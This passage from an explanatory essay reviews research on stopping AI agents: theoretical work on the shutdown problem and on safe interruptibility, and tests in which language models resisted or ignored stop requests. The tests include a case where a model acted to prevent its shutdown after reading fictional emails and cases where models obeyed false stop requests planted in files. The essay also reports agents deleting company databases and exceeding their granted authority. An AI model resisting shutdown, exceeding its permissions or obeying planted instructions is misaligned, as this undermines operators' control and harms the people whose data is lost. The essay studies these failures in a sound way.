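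This is a problem for a rule that an agent must always wait. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. But in their model, letting the human make every decision does not worsen the outcome if the agent can pass on everything it has observed. In practice, an employee could not read a complete record of a long migration. A short alert would supply the most important information: which database the agent will delete and whether a backup exists.

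Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* reaches a more pessimistic result. Its three theorems suggest that an agent meeting a few seemingly harmless conditions will often interfere with its shutdown button, either to prevent it from being pressed or to get it pressed, even when that means giving up something it values. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects to one of these conditions, that the agent cares only about what happens after it tries to manipulate the button, and not about whether it tried. An agent that gives weight to people's requests would care about this once someone had asked it to stop. Thorstad compares it to his dog, which would rather eat something unpleasant it has found but drops it when told to. The objection is sound, but developers still have to train an agent to give those requests enough weight.

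### Safely interruptible agents

An agent could also learn from experience to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or do more valuable work carrying boxes in from outside. If it rains while the robot is outside, an operator shuts it down and carries it in. The robot loses its reward on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although the operator never wanted that.

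In "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change imposed on the robot's behaviour, not as part of the task. While interrupted, the robot follows a substitute policy, such as stopping. The robot is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

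Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, update their estimate of an action's value from the reward r and the value Q of what comes next. They differ in which next action they count:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (Q of the best next action)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (Q of the next action actually taken)

If an operator forces the robot to stop, Sarsa uses the forced stop to update its estimates, which lowers the estimated value of the actions that led to it, while Q-learning uses the best action the robot could have taken. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

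The proof for these methods covers only a finite environment in which the agent can always get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action indefinitely. A company's database doesn't qualify, because an agent that permanently deletes data can't return to the earlier state. The designer must also have specified the rewards correctly. Developers mostly train language models by other methods, so the proof doesn't directly apply to those models.

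An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to resist a stop, but it is in tension with the aviation approach because it also has no reason to prepare for one. In the migration, it might leave both databases incomplete for hours because this was slightly faster. The developer would have to require transactions or safe stopping points separately. A good design therefore has to plan for interruption without giving the agent a reason to avoid it.

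### Tests of whether models accept shutdown

Since 2025, researchers have tested how language models respond to shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would lead to their shutdown. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An added instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

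Researchers disagree about what this shows. A team at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three models, even when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them. That suggests the resistance came from pursuing the assigned task and didn't require anything like a survival instinct. Thorstad adds that the maths problems had no harmful consequences, so the result is weak evidence that an agent would resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

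The explanation matters less to an ordinary operator, because an agent that keeps working to finish its task is still hard to stop. One theoretical reason to expect this behavior is that almost any task is easier to complete if the agent is still running. Clearer instructions help, but only if someone has foreseen the conflict. Airbus's 1991 caution about overriding the autopilot had a similar weakness.

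Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a stop request at different points in recordings of agents doing software work and observed how seven models responded. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a notice that the team had cancelled the task. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases on the three sets of tasks.

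The averages hide large differences between models. On the command-line tasks, which had the highest failure rate, three models accounted for more than nine-tenths of the failures.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | False stop requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
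| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. Their stated reasons included doubts about the request, the priority of the task and being nearly finished. One model received a warning that its budget was running out, with an order to stop, and decided to apply its fix quickly. This is the closest the tests come to an autopilot trimming against the pilot, because the intervention prompted more of the work that the operator wanted to end. However, a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour.

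On the command-line tasks, 29% of the failures were explicit refusals or requests for delay. Most of the others were attempts to continue the work, which an operator watching only for refusals would have missed.

These tests cover the stop signal better than the rest of the migration example. Biyani and colleagues blocked the commands that models issued after a stop request, so their results can't show what state an agent would have left behind. They also didn't test whether an agent would try to prevent the request from being sent. Thorstad mentions a relevant 2025 experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails about a supervisor's plan to shut it down and acted to prevent the shutdown. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Other models, used as judges, easily identified the two test sets based on standard benchmarks as tests, but were less sure about the set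 based on real developers' conversations.

### When the overseer is wrong or too slow

One argument against a general power to override is that the overseer may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. An employee supervising an expert agent is much more capable than a toddler, but may still misunderstand a migration that is going well. As agents improve, p in the inequality above rises, so waiting stops being worthwhile at a lower rate of human error.

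Deference can also make an agent less useful when nobody makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence justified strengthened its incentive to wait but eventually reduced its value to the human. The reduction was sharper when the robot had many actions to choose from. Thorstad makes a similar criticism of a proposal to train agents to have no preference about how long they keep running. In simple grid games, such an agent often passes up rewards it could have collected by extending the game. He calls this loss a "safety tax".

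A mistaken or malicious stop can do direct harm. The last column of the table above shows how often models obeyed a false stop request hidden in a file or query result. The models had no way to check a signature in these trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request but obeyed 26 of the 32 false ones, while Qwen obeyed none of the false ones but ignored nearly half of the genuine ones. Biyani and colleagues concluded that without a way to check the source, agents reduce one kind of failure at the expense of the other. A signature check should help with both, although it could prevent a bystander without the right key from stopping an obvious disaster.

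The aviation approach partly answers these objections because it reduces the harm from a wrong override. If the migration stops with the old database still complete and in use, the company loses some time and can then find out whether the employee was right. Deciding who knows best is urgent only when stopping is itself dangerous, such as when an agent controls a hospital's power supply.

Speed is a harder objection. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes another case, in which an agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. A developer who noticed at once and needed ten seconds to stop it would still have lost more than 4,600 files.

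If an agent does irreversible damage at a rate of v per second and people need t seconds to stop it, the damage will total vt. One remedy is to limit v, so a company that could tolerate losing 100 records, with staff who respond within a minute, would have to limit the agent to 100 deletions a minute. At that rate, clearing an old database of ten million records would take more than two months. It would be more practical to make deletion reversible, for example by hiding the records at once but keeping them for 30 days, or to require a person's approval before the agent deletes anything.

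Such limits have to work outside the agent, because an instruction given to the agent may fail, as Yue's instruction to wait for approval did. In a study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs, according to SmarterArticles.
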